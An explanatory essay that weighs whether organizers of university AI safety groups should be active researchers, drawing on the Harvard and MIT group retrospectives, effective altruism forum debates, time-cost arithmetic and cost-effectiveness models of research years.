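# Should organizers of AI safety university groups be active researchers themselves?

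## What the Harvard and MIT groups reported about their leaders

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, through technical research or policy. Much of the technical research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. University AI safety groups are student organizations that teach the subject and help their members start careers in it. In 2024, *AI safety university organizing* pooled the opinions of organizers from 13 groups and put the total number of groups at about 70, up from nearly zero a few years earlier. Student organizers disagree about whether to do research themselves or put their time into the group. Part of that debate goes back to December 2022, when organizers at Harvard and MIT published a retrospective on a semester of very fast growth, which they credited partly to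 leaders with research experience.

### What a group does in a term, and who does it

Organizers begin the term by recruiting through course mailing lists and student clubs. They read applications and sort the people they accept into small sections. Each section then works through an intro fellowship, a course of weekly readings and discussion for newcomers that usually lasts six to ten weeks. *Get Involved*, from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), describes a fall 2026 fellowship that lasts eight weeks, with sections of about ten fellows, two facilitators, dinner in the group's office and no homework. People who finish can apply for membership, which includes access to the office at any hour, weekly discussions of new research and small meetings with visiting researchers. MAIA also helps run machine learning bootcamps outside term and holds a weekend workshop with the Harvard group each semester.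 Some groups run research projects for their members, although the organizers of the 13 groups reported "at most mixed success" with these.

Outsiders easily confuse organizers, who run the group's programs, recruitment, money and events, with facilitators, who lead reading group discussions and may have no part in running the organization. The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), kept the two roles clearly separate. In a guide for other groups that seems to date from spring 2023, HAIST advised organizers to have someone else print the readings, fetch the food and book the room, so that facilitators had almost nothing to do except show up and lead. The guide estimates about 15 hours for outreach, another 15 for handling applications, and an hour and a half per section in each week of the course. With 13 sections, as in the fall of 2022, the weekly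 work alone comes to almost 20 hours.

Arguments about organizers and research also tend to treat context, research experience and active research as the same thing. Context is knowledge of the field's problems, people and current work. A student can acquire a fair amount of it without doing research, by finishing an intro fellowship and continuing to read new papers. Research experience means having done research at some time, in AI safety or a related technical subject. Nikola Jurković, deputy director of the Harvard group, gained some in the summer of 2024, when he interned at METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own (AISST, 2024). He could draw on that experience in the fall whether or not he was still doing research.

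An active researcher is someone who does research in the same months that they organize. Naomi Bashkansky was one when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) profiled her. She directed the Harvard group's technical programs, co-ran an introductory reading group and led weekend training in machine learning, while spending her days on research and classes. The semester before, she had worked with a Harvard professor and a graduate student on measuring how chatbots gradually stop following their instructions.

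### A "research-focused" club

Xander Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, helped start HAIST in the spring of 2022. He told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that he decided to start the group after he had begun machine learning research and come across the argument that increasingly powerful AI might be dangerous. Three months after HAIST started, he announced it to organizers elsewhere as a "research-focused" student group and encouraged them to copy it.

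The phrase mostly described what members read and talked about. Davies focused the website and the meetings on research, with little general talk of existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or future). Members met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, ate dinner, spent about half the time reading papers in silence, and then discussed them. He expected the emphasis on research to attract newcomers, and he thought taking part in research would give members skills and some credibility with employers. But the group had not yet started its own research projects, which it planned for the fall, with one to three students on each and PhD students as likely advisers.

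Davies wrote that the meetings probably would not have worked unless the leaders and a few core members already had a background in alignment, "maybe AGISF or equivalent". AGISF is AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course originally designed by Richard Ngo, later a researcher at OpenAI. Davies explained that leaders with that background could pick good readings without much effort. This sets the bar at roughly one course and doesn't require leaders to have done research.

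Davies also attributed a big part of HAIST's early success to the full semester of outreach about existential risk that preceded it, which supplied people who were already interested. That outreach included free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. He also credited his decision to admit only students who were considering a career in alignment. By the time of the announcement, the club had a little over 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering such careers.

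### The retrospective of December 2022

By the end of that year the small weekly reading group had become two large organizations, HAIST and MAIA. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (Davies, Marks and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened. GreaterWrong (2022), which mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the post 2 December 2022 and lists seven authors, including Davies, Bashkansky and intro fellowship organizer Sam Marks.

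The fellowship drew more than 230 applicants over three months. About 130 of them enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the post appeared. A separate program paired 20 student research fellows with mentors in AI safety and governance. Two retreats brought in 85 different people. Over a dozen organizers each spent more than ten hours a week on these programs, and several spent most of their working time on them.

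Davies, Marks and colleagues named five important things that had worked: outreach aimed at technically strong students, HAIST's office, the reading groups themselves, a large time commitment, and "well-contextualized leadership". They explained the last by reporting that many of the people involved in running the programs, including nearly all of the facilitators, had experience with AI safety research. This is looser than the phrase suggests, because it is not a claim about directors and presidents specifically.

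The post gives details only about the facilitators. All but one had done research on the topic of the group they led. Most were PhD students, and some had finished a doctorate, did research full-time, or had worked in relevant laboratories. One of the organizers added in the comments that Davies was the only intro fellowship facilitator who was neither a PhD student nor working full-time on AI safety. There is no count of how many of the dozen or more organizers had ever done research, or how many were doing any that semester.

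At least one of the leaders was probably an active researcher. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed a common explanation for two odd patterns in how neural networks learn. The paper came out in March 2023, when Davies, who founded HAIST, was its director. But in reporting on the group, he and his co-authors did not give his research as a reason for its success.

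People often draw a stronger lesson from the retrospective, that groups work best when their leaders do alignment research. An early summary by one reader, posted beneath a copy of the text, changed "many of the people involved" to leadership and facilitators in general. The popular lesson also replaces facilitators with organizers and past research with current research, and the retrospective supports neither change. It also lists nearly full-time organizing among the successes, which could be cited as a reason to drop research, since a student who spends most of the working week on a group has little time left for it.

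### Whether research experience explains the result

Even the narrower claim, that experienced facilitators made the programs better, rests on the judgement of the people who ran them. Davies, Marks and colleagues wrote that they thought the facilitators' experience improved the groups' educational quality and discussion and gave the programs credibility. This is plausible, and they had watched the sections first-hand, but they didn't compare experienced facilitators with inexperienced ones. They sometimes tested readings by giving different texts to different sections to see which went better, but they could hardly have done the same for facilitators when all but one had research experience.

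Other factors may also have produced a good semester. HAIST had a well-placed office, which its organizers credited with many meetings between members and newcomers that would not otherwise have happened. It served food and printed the readings. It started from Ngo's curriculum, which the organizers thought far better than anything they could have written from scratch. The groups also selected their students. They advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, asked well-connected members to recommend the program to friends by direct message, and then turned away about two in five applicants. People selected this way are likely to do well under many kinds of facilitator. The Harvard group's later record is hard to interpret for the same reason. When AISST celebrated more than 24 papers and policy works that its members released after 1 June 2024, it acknowledged that many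 members "come to AISST equipped to contribute".

A follow-up from January 2023, *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, lists facilitator quality as one factor alongside smooth operations, a high bar for admission and printed readings. Participants rated the program 8.6 out of 10, and their average answer on how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 to 7.4. That rise is hard to interpret because different people answered the two surveys. About 45 percent of participants answered the first and 65 percent the second, and around 40 percent dropped out in between, so those who answered at the end were disproportionately the ones who liked the program. The post attributes part of the rise to selection.

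MAIA's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that research experience explains a group's success. The retrospective praises the facilitators of both groups, yet the MIT programs lost many more participants. More than half of the roughly 130 people who enrolled in the programs at the two universities had stopped coming by early December. If the 40 percent figure in the follow-up is for Harvard, as it appears to be, MIT's losses must have been well above half. Davies, Marks and colleagues were still working out why. They suggested that the causes might be the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends taking part together, and a dislike of reading groups that was peculiar to MIT, but they did not suggest that MIT's facilitators knew less.

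At the other extreme, the two AI governance reading groups began with 15 people and kept 14. A commenter from Stanford guessed that most of these people were already interested in governance, in which case selection would again explain the retention. Nearly every facilitator had a research background, yet retention ranged from about 46 percent in the intro fellowship to 93 percent in the governance groups, so something else must account for most of the difference. Experienced facilitators may still be necessary but not sufficient, or they may improve what people learn without affecting whether they stay.

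The semester was also a poor test of a research-centered group because little research took place. The organizers had planned to spend more time on upskilling (study and practice that prepare people for work in the field) and on supporting research, but they had so many good applicants that they put more time into the intro fellowship. The program for research fellows did not start until late October, and most of the students in it got little done. Davies, Marks and colleagues listed as one of their mistakes that they put too little effort into getting existing members to do research during term. In the comments, an organizer guessed that six to ten projects were under way, that almost none of the students on them had done research before, and that most of the value lay in upskilling. Most full members were too busy to join.

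### What the organizers said afterwards

In the comment thread, someone who had helped to start a group at the University of Southern California wrote that nobody there had the research background of Harvard's PhD students, and asked whether students should lead research projects anyway. The organizer who replied advised against it if the group had no experienced mentors, though an hour a week from a mentor would be plenty. The organizer thought students would learn little from projects they came up with themselves, and that a badly mentored project could put them off the subject. Training in machine learning seemed almost as valuable to the organizer and much easier to do well. On this view, a group without research experience should offer different activities, but can still be well worth running.

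The same organizer ranked the activities open to a technically able student who had finished the intro fellowship: research first, then further training in machine learning, then reading groups, then outreach. This is the closest the retrospective comes to recommending research, but it is about how a capable member should spend their time, not whether the group benefits when its organizers follow that advice.

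Marks returned to the question of facilitators in the guide for other groups. He thought it mattered most that they understood alignment, could explain how the parts of the curriculum fitted together, and could connect those parts to current work. HAIST had so far used only facilitators with research experience, but the guide calls this "a luxury" that came from having many involved members. Marks did not want other groups to relax their standards much, and he advised them to run fewer sections with better facilitators than they would by default. The standard he described is knowledge of the field, and research is one way to get it. Neither Davies nor Marks is known to have said that organizers in particular need to be doing research.

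### The two groups today

HAIST appears to have continued as AISST, which still uses HAIST's web address and counts the fall 2022 fellowship as its first. AISST tells applicants it has around 95 members, up from the 35 Harvard and MIT students the Crimson counted in March 2023. MAIA reports hundreds of members and funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a parent organization with its own staff, supports both groups. They still hold workshops together, and edwardf8 (2026), who visited from Carnegie Mellon, described the March 2026 workshop in *Are we cooked?*.

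Both groups have also kept the practice that the retrospective praised. AISST promises facilitators with AI safety research experience for its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, and MAIA makes the same promise. In 2022 nearly all of the intro fellowship's facilitators were PhD students or professionals, but AISST now draws them from its own members, including upper-year undergraduates. After a few years of running fellowships, the group can apparently train some of its own facilitators, which a new group cannot do.

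## Why doing research might make someone a better organizer

Much of the case for organizers doing research comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and treats AI safety as one of its main causes. *Link post for 2022 July EA Updates* (2022) lists two forum posts that make versions of this case: Emma Williamson's *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *There is no separate "community building" track*. Both came out at the end of June 2022, five months before the Harvard and MIT retrospective, and discuss effective altruism groups in general.

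Williamson was an organizer herself. Posting as emma-w1, she described herself as a Stanford student on a full-time grant for community building that summer. She thought most organizers spent far too much of their time on what she called marketing, which she defined broadly enough to include posters, one-to-one outreach, booking venues and even running intro fellowships. She made four claims about it:

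- It wastes the most promising members, who tend to become the organizers and could be learning more valuable skills.
- It damages the group's thinking, because newcomers start defending the ideas before they have examined them.
- It leaves members with fewer skills, so that organizing becomes the default career for people who never tested anything else.
- It gives other students the impression of a "Ponzi scheme", a group that recruits people mainly so that they can recruit more people.

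The claims about wasted talent and missing skills also apply to AI safety groups, since a strong computer science student who books rooms loses the same hours in either kind of group. The claim about thinking applies less well, because, as one commenter pointed out, most of the harm Williamson described comes from promotion, and organizing a talk or a fellowship doesn't obviously make anyone reason worse. Organizers of an AI safety fellowship at least spend their time around the subject.

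Williamson wanted organizers to spend at least half of their time for the group on upskilling. Her suggestions included critiquing articles, entering forecasting competitions, taking an internship and spending a few hours a week on one problem. Here too, an organizer could follow all of this advice without being an active researcher.

### Credibility

If an organizer tells students that AI may be the most important problem of their lifetimes, an able student may well wonder why the organizer spends the week on mailing lists. A commenter on Williamson's post raised this question and added that the people who had best motivated them to work on hard problems were working on such problems themselves. The argument depends on students noticing how organizers spend their time, taking it as a sign of sincerity, and not counting recruiting as work on the problem.

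That last assumption is the weakest. An organizer who brings in five good researchers may do more for the field than one who does research alone, and can say so when a student asks. Another commenter, who led a student group, said several promising people had told them they would not have got involved otherwise. One participant in the discussion recalled that many of the organizers who had drawn in the most people made the group their main focus outside their studies and had no significant engagement with direct work (work on the problem itself, such as research or policy). Someone replied that a few of these organizers had also been rather obsessive about understanding the problems. Neither person had counted such organizers, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that organizers can recruit well without doing visible research.

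The organizer's answer is less convincing if the people they recruit also go on to recruit, because a skeptical student can fairly ask when anyone will start doing the research.

Past research experience would satisfy most such students. An organizer who spent last summer on a project and intends to go back to it has shown that their concern is sincere, even if they spend this term entirely on logistics. The founder of Yale's effective altruism group asked for even less, and thought organizers could reasonably spend most of their group time on marketing as long as they were learning useful things in their classes and members could see that they had other serious interests.

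### Attraction

The argument from attraction is that organizers influence who joins. People judge a group partly by its leaders, and they prefer leaders who are like them or like the people they hope to become. A group run by keen recruiters will therefore mostly attract people who like recruiting, when the field mostly needs people who can do research. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, warned that student groups that focused on engaging many newcomers were driving away many of the people effective altruism needed most. Williamson expected the same effect, and thought it would be worse where organizers didn't understand the problems well enough to persuade careful thinkers.

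One commenter imagined two groups whose websites differ only in their members' profiles. Students in the first group have held relevant internships and co-written a paper, while those in the second have done nothing similar. The commenter was fairly confident that the first group would attract the right people, and suspected that the second might do net harm, with each year's intake weaker than the last. This is an intuition, and nobody in the discussion had compared real groups.

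Organizers who do research may not attract stronger students, because students may choose a club for what it offers them and care little about what its president does. Joshua Clymer, who had run marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, made this case to AI safety groups. One of his posters had invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but talented machine learning students did not. He concluded that ambitious students want to build their careers, and recommended that safety groups imitate Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student club whose roughly 50 members each spend 15 hours a week on projects and courses. Neither members nor organizers are paid, and the club accepts only about 7 percent of applicants. Its projects often become published papers. Clymer also reported that organizers at the University of Southern California had tried a course full of technical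 projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in the first semester.

The Berkeley club isn't a safety group, so its success shows that demanding research projects attract skilled students, but not that those students will care about safety. A commenter involved with the Oxford group said this was a main reason Oxford placed its research projects after a round of AGISF, the introductory course that HAIST also used. Machine learning students want research experience so badly that many would join for that alone, and the group might end up training people to make AI systems more powerful. Clymer replied that a group could require a technical training program first and see who took an interest in the risks. He also expected the club's social life to shift people's attitudes. Both ideas seem reasonable, although students who want a research place have an incentive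 to appear interested.

If Clymer is right about what attracts people, the group has to offer research and find someone to supervise it, but the supervisor doesn't have to be an organizer. He suggested asking graduate students. The imaginary websites support a similar conclusion, because an internship or a paper still looks good on a profile after the work has ended. The group's appeal therefore depends on its visible members' research experience, and hardly at all on whether the organizers are doing research this term.

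### Example

Williamson thought that members copy what their leaders do. New members see the most committed people handing out flyers and conclude that commitment means handing out flyers. The habit of recruiting therefore spreads through a group faster than knowledge, which is harder to pass on.

Some testimony supports her. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former university group president recalled feeling pressure to hold a retreat because "that's what all good community builders do". None of the participants came away taking effective altruism seriously, and the president felt like a failure. But the president was following a norm among organizers elsewhere, so the story is clearer evidence of imitation between groups than within one.

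Even if members copy their leaders, they can only copy what they see. If an organizer spends twenty hours a week in a laboratory but only hands out dinner at meetings, most members won't see the research. Williamson's remedy was for organizers to decide what would be most useful for their own learning, do that, and invite others along. An organizer who needs to read a research report can turn it into a reading group, and one who is planning a career can hold a session where everyone does the same. When someone asks what the club does, the organizer can invite them to the next session.

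Commenters liked the idea but doubted that a new group could use it. One thought that learning together works only once at least three people are seriously committed, and that a new group may have to recruit more than it would like until it has them. Another thought that a sole organizer might be right to spend 90 percent of the time on emails, food and one-to-one conversations, because the group would not exist without them. A third had declined to organize at university because "it's better to skill up" and now regretted it, having underestimated how many other students would be interested. Williamson thought intro fellowships and a small amount of broad outreach were generally useful, and conceded that her model might slow growth.

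Established groups also struggle to accommodate newcomers. A first-year who is new to AI safety and joins a discussion of a technical report will understand very little and may not come back. The commenter who raised this suggested having many more individual conversations with interested people. Another, who had organized a biosecurity group, proposed different activities for different levels: newcomers read the basic papers together, people with some knowledge present their ideas for criticism, and experts hold seminars to keep up with the field. That group eventually ended because its core members had learned enough to concentrate on direct work. The organizer didn't consider this a bad outcome, and it probably wasn't for the members, but it left the next year's students without a group to join.

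The argument that organizers set an example for members is the only one that depends on what organizers are doing now, because members can't copy a project that a leader finished two summers ago. But organizers who are actively upskilling would set much the same example as those doing research, provided that members can see the work and take part.

### Teaching and judgement

A researcher should be able to choose better readings, answer harder questions and recognize when a student project is unlikely to succeed. Hawking described a newcomer whose organizers invited criticism of the basic arguments and thanked him for it, but had no satisfying reply. An organizer who knew the subject would have given a better answer. The manager of a grant program for organizers cited this story as a reason to set time aside for learning, and gave reading through the AGISF texts that spring as a personal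 example.

The weak point of the teaching argument is its assumption that useful knowledge comes mainly from doing research. Cotton-Barratt's post recommended that organizers spend at least 20 percent of their time "obsessing over the details of what's needed in direct work", though it is often remembered as asking them to spend that time on direct work itself. He saw doing some of the work as one way to understand it, but he also recommended reading and especially talking to people in the field about what was holding them back. He argued that direct work is complicated, so people who build a community to support it without understanding the work can easily build the wrong thing. He exempted support staff who don't decide what a group should do. After commenters objected that separate careers in recruiting and organizing did exist, he agreed that his title was overstated and changed it to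 *Let's not have a separate "community building" camp*.

Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had come to agree with Cotton-Barratt less than she once did. She thought it was somewhere between helpful and necessary for anyone who recruits by talking to people to understand the work substantially better than their audience does. But she found that many valuable projects needed little of this knowledge. When she asked AI safety researchers whom they wanted to hire, they kept saying roughly the same thing, that they wanted very clever, hardworking people who understood the goals and had a gift for mathematics or computer science. The finer disagreements between research programs made almost no difference to whom she should look for. She had also spent several years on biosecurity strategy and formed detailed views of her own, but these helped her broader decisions less than she expected.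 She thought catching up with trusted experts every six months would have helped nearly as much. She put her own figure at 5 to 10 percent.

Zabel's evidence applies better to some of an organizer's tasks than to others. Deciding which departments to email is a lot like her grantmaking and requires only a rough idea of what the field needs. Leading a discussion with a sharp second-year student is the kind of spoken work for which she thought deeper understanding mattered, but context is enough for most of it too, since the student will mostly ask about published arguments. Past research experience probably does help with judging projects, because someone who has never seen a research project fail will find it hard to tell a slow start from a dead end.

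It is less clear whether that experience has to be recent. Cotton-Barratt thought knowledge would become outdated after about five years. Another commenter wanted new organizers to begin with about six months of intensive research or other direct work, after which 20 percent of their time might be enough. A software developer who worked on the Effective Altruism Forum had spent a week on eliciting latent knowledge, an open alignment problem about getting a model to report what it knows, and asked whether that had made any difference to their work on the forum. Cotton-Barratt guessed that it had helped a little, but that spending half the week on the problem and half asking people why it mattered would have helped more.

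### What 20 percent of the time costs

A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, objected to the 20 percent figure because people on larger teams often have only 30 to 60 percent of their time free for their top priority. In a 40-hour week, a side project at 20 percent takes eight hours. That would cut the time left for the top priority by a third, from 24 hours to 16, for someone with 60 percent free, and by two thirds, from 12 hours to four, for someone with 30 percent free. This assumes that the side project comes entirely out of the free hours, which is realistic if the person's other duties can't shrink.

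The first person would have to become one and a half times as productive in the remaining hours to get as much done as before, and the second three times as productive. Cotton-Barratt guessed that if 80,000 Hours doubled its knowledge of the problems without spending any time on it, its impact would rise by about 30 percent, and he later gave a range of 20 to 100 percent. A gain of 30 percent would make up for neither loss, and a gain of 100 percent would make up for only the first. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotton-Barratt, because knowledge gained this year stays useful in later years, and a side project may be valuable in itself. He and the commenter also disagreed less than it might seem from these numbers, because the commenter thought that many staff at 80,000 Hours already spent 20 percent or more of their time learning about the problems, mostly in the course of their ordinary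 work.

Students differ from these staff in ways that support both a higher and a lower share. Cotton-Barratt thought Williamson's figure of half was a reasonable default for student organizers, who are early in their careers, but too high for most professionals. But an organizer who runs a small group alone has many fixed duties, and if those take up 70 percent of the time, half is impossible and even 20 percent is difficult.

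Cotton-Barratt said that organizers could set aside this time for ten weeks a year, or for one year in five, instead of every week. Ten weeks is about the length of a summer internship, so a student could reach 20 percent over the summer without giving up organizing time during term. The student would return in the fall with research experience and recent context, and would not need to be an active researcher while running the group.

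## What research and organizing cost each other in time

Organizers who do research during term have less time for other things, but nobody has properly measured how organizers spend their time. Williamson estimated in 2022 that over 60 percent of organizers spent more than 70 to 80 percent of their group time on what she called marketing. She based this on conversations with other organizers, who spent about five minutes on a rough calculation, and she hoped someone would run a proper survey. She also counted running fellowships as marketing, though safety groups do much of their teaching through them. By her estimate, an organizer who did ten hours of marketing a week had between 2.5 and 4.5 hours for upskilling.

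*The Tree of Life* (2022), Stanford AI Alignment's plan for its first year, allots ten hours of an organizer's week: four for leading two reading groups of eight students each, two and a half for five half-hour conversations with individual members, and three and a half for running one event. This supports 16 newcomers and five core members. Its author called this a very rough calculation and wouldn't have recommended the model to a new community without an established effective altruism group or at least four part-time organizers. The ten hours exclude recruitment, which happens mostly before term.

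*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, reports that programs in the first year of their group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) took more time and energy than they had planned. Facilitators of the weekly policy reading group spent two to four hours choosing readings and preparing each session, for an average of about five people. The Stanford plan allowed two hours in total for a reading group.

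### Taking five hours from fifteen

Suppose an organizer has 15 hours a week for the group and gives five of them to research. For the group to lose nothing, the organizer would have to get as much done in the remaining ten hours as in the original 15, which means being 50 percent more productive per hour. Giving up a fifth of the time would require a gain of 25 percent, and giving up half, as Williamson recommended for upskilling, would require the organizer to become twice as productive.

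Research is unlikely to raise productivity that much, because it helps with only some of the work and not with tasks like booking a room. If four of the remaining ten hours go to teaching, as in the Stanford plan, and the other six are no more productive than before, each teaching hour has to become 2.25 times as productive. Justice, a PhD student who ran UBC's technical training program, thought a research background helped a lot with answering questions, but that someone who had worked through the exercises and knew the programming tools well could do the job.

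The organizer may still be right to give up the five hours, since the research may be valuable in itself. How much research time organizing takes away also depends on what the organizer would otherwise do. Justice would have worked as a teaching assistant instead, which would have taken more time, so running the program left more time for research. Justice generally advised safety researchers to do research rather than facilitate, but thought a Saturday of facilitating could be worthwhile if it didn't harm the following week's work.

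### Whether outreach works part-time

The example assumes that every hour of organizing is worth the same. One commenter on Williamson's post thought that someone who spends 15 hours a week on outreach probably achieves more than three times as much as someone who spends five. If so, cutting an organizer's hours reduces what they achieve by a larger percentage than the cut itself. If an organizer achieves four times as much in 15 hours as in five, and the hours in between follow the same curve, then they achieve only about 60 percent as much in ten hours as in 15. The organizer in the example would have to become 67 percent more productive, instead of 50 percent.

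Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, gave a general reason for such rising returns in *Increasing returns to effort are common*. People who share a job have to keep each other informed, and the time this takes grows roughly with the square of their number. If each of *n* people gives the others an *x*-minute update, the meeting uses *n*²*x* minutes of working time. Three organizers who each work five hours a week lose three of their 15 hours to a one-hour weekly meeting that a single organizer working 15 hours wouldn't need. The UBC group had this problem as it took on more people, and stopped inviting everyone to its leadership meetings by default.

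Habryka also listed cases where returns fall, including work that needs little coordination. Putting up more posters is probably an example, since most students will have seen the first few. Where returns do rise, they may rise for research too. If research followed the same curve as outreach in the example, an organizer who spent ten hours on one and five on the other would achieve 60 percent of a full 15-hour effort in the first and 25 percent in the second. If the two are equally valuable, the total is 85 percent of what 15 hours on either would achieve. This favors doing research in a block, such as a summer, over doing a few hours every week.

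Cotton-Barratt replied to the commenter that 15 hours might well achieve more than three times as much as five, but not vastly more, and that the benefits of staying close to direct work would usually outweigh the difference. He also thought professionals who had spent years learning what the field needed could do mass outreach, so students didn't have to. The commenter largely accepted this, agreeing that if full-time staff covered mass outreach, students could by default put their skills and careers first and do some quieter recruiting on the side.

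The dispute therefore depended on whether anyone else would do the work, which varies by campus. The Harvard and MIT groups have a parent organization with its own staff. The founders at UBC struggled all year just to find rooms.

### Counting in research years

Organizing and research produce different things, so comparing them requires a common unit. In the comments on the Stanford plan, someone, apparently Trevor Levin, proposed "quality-adjusted AI Safety research years", which are years of safety research weighted by how good the research is. A student can estimate how many of these years their recruits will add and how many of their own they will lose by organizing.

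Levin thought field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people so that more direct work gets done) would probably not be a net gain for exceptionally promising students. He told them to think of a year of field-building as taking away the last year of their career, presumably because people who start a year late still have to spend a year as beginners. But he thought students with no reason yet to consider themselves exceptional could probably add many research years by organizing, especially at a top university.

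A second invented example shows how much depends on the inputs. An organizer recruits two people who each do three years of safety research at 0.6 times the standard quality. The organizer's counterfactual share, the part of this research that would not have happened without the organizer, is 25 percent. The gain is 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.9 years of standard-quality research. If organizing takes half a year of such research away from the organizer, it is worth doing.

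If the share is 10 percent, the gain falls to 0.36 and the organizer should have done research instead. Research is also the better choice if the share stays at 25 percent but the organizer is three times as productive as the standard researcher, because the loss is then 1.5. The break-even share is about 14 percent for an ordinary organizer, and few organizers could tell whether their own share is above or below that. For the more productive organizer, it is about 42 percent.

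The UBC group's results are a reason for some caution about that share. Lucy and Josh asked participants in their technical introduction whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average answer rose only from 3.41 in the first session to 3.69 in the last, and the median didn't change. With only 22 answers in the first session and 16 in the last, even that small rise may be noise. This surprised Josh, who had expected strong arguments to change many students' plans. The founders knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had played a part in at least some of those decisions. At a share of 25 percent, those seven careers would count as fewer than two, for a leadership team that had grown to 12.

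The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, used a similar unit in its 2023 model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. One unit is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberately misleading inputs). For each participant, the model multiplies expected research hours by weights for job type, ability, topic, productivity, the chance of staying in AI and the delay before the work happens. It then subtracts the research the participant would have done without the program.

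| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, one scientist can add 84 research years in a single year because that scientist is ten times as able as average and moves from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as the standard. By this measure, a year of an entire student group is worth about seven months of such a scientist's time, but far more than one talented PhD student's five years. The stipends are probably the closest match to an undergraduate organizer's alternative, and they do more than twice as well per dollar as the group.

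The model was meant to help funders choose between programs, so it can't settle how a student should spend their time. It treats organizers' time as a wage cost and leaves out the research they would have done. The Center also described most of its inputs as first guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and found that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter.

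The Center assumed that research is worth 20 percent less for each year it is delayed, because early work has more influence on a young field. If the two recruits in the example don't start for three years, their contribution falls from 0.9 to about 0.37, which is less than the half year the organizer gives up now. The same discount undermines Levin's advice to count the last year of a career, since a year of research 30 years from now would be worth about a tenth of a percent of one today.

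### Putting one's own research first

The 2025 post *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* recommends that organizers who do impactful research protect their time for it. Its author expected AI systems to take over most safety research once they could do nearly all remote work. If that happens soon, recruits who need many years of training will arrive too late, so the author wanted groups to focus on people who could contribute within two or three years.

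The author told organizers not to give up full-time research to do more organizing, and to choose activities that helped their research, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. Those who weren't doing impactful research were told to seriously consider whether they could be within two or three years. If so, they could use the group to prepare.

The author also supported this advice by claiming that the most impactful careers to come out of safety groups had often been those of the organizers. This is plausible, but there is an obvious selection effect. Williamson guessed that about 70 percent of a group's most promising members ended up organizing, and many of them would have had good careers without a group.

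Organizing may also have helped their careers, and if it did, the same history is a reason to organize. Some of the founders at UBC first connected with conferences, workshops and fellowships elsewhere through running the group. Supporting the advice would require comparing organizers who protected their research time with similar organizers who didn't, and nobody appears to have done this.

One person who had started a safety club in college regretted much of the time they spent on it, because they could have been gaining skills and experience in direct work. They believed their direct work had since achieved significantly more than the club. Their account is useful because organizers may not notice this loss until later, but it comes from someone whose direct work went well. The student from the previous section had the opposite regret, having chosen upskilling over organizing.

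### The shortage of generalists

Much of the recent case for organizing comes from Kairos (2026), which funds and supports university groups. In April, it argued that the field lacked generalists (people who run programs, manage operations or start organizations) more than it lacked researchers. It repeated this argument in September, when it announced $50 million in new funding, and called the shortage of generalists a growing bottleneck.

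Topaz, agucova and Bates had made that argument in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They counted about 20 research fellowships that would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programs for other work that would train around 300. Organizations told them that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might draw hundreds of applications but at most five from people who met the core requirements. The usual way into non-research jobs was to run a strong university group and hope that a field-building organization noticed.

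If this is right, some students give up much less by organizing than the research-year examples suggest, because the hours they spend on the group train them for a job that is hard to fill. That training does little for students who are set on research, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, suggests that most organizers still are. Topaz and colleagues thought the field was getting less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10 percent, so a student who could reach the top 10 percent has less reason to switch. They also avoided saying that generalists mattered more than researchers.

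The shortage may also be of people with more experience than a student has. Several participants in the inquiry behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement took years to develop. A student organizer knows plenty about AI safety but has little professional experience.

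In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training program, argued that people who start organizations and training programs multiply the number of researchers. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He reported that trainee applications to MATS were growing 80% a year, but the number of working researchers was growing only 25% a year. At 25% a year, the field would become about six times larger in eight years.

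A commenter objected that leaders in AI safety get no market feedback when they are wrong, so they need their own understanding of the problems, which comes from actively working on them. The commenter thought MATS suffered because almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, and claimed that half of recent trainees could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this and pointed to trainees' improving technical skills. He thought all founders should test their ideas on others, and that founders of research organizations often need to publish original research to do this, but other founders don't.

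In terms of the invented example, they disagreed about the quality of the recruits. If organizers who do no research attract people who are technically able but confused about safety, 0.6 is too high and the gain from organizing is smaller.

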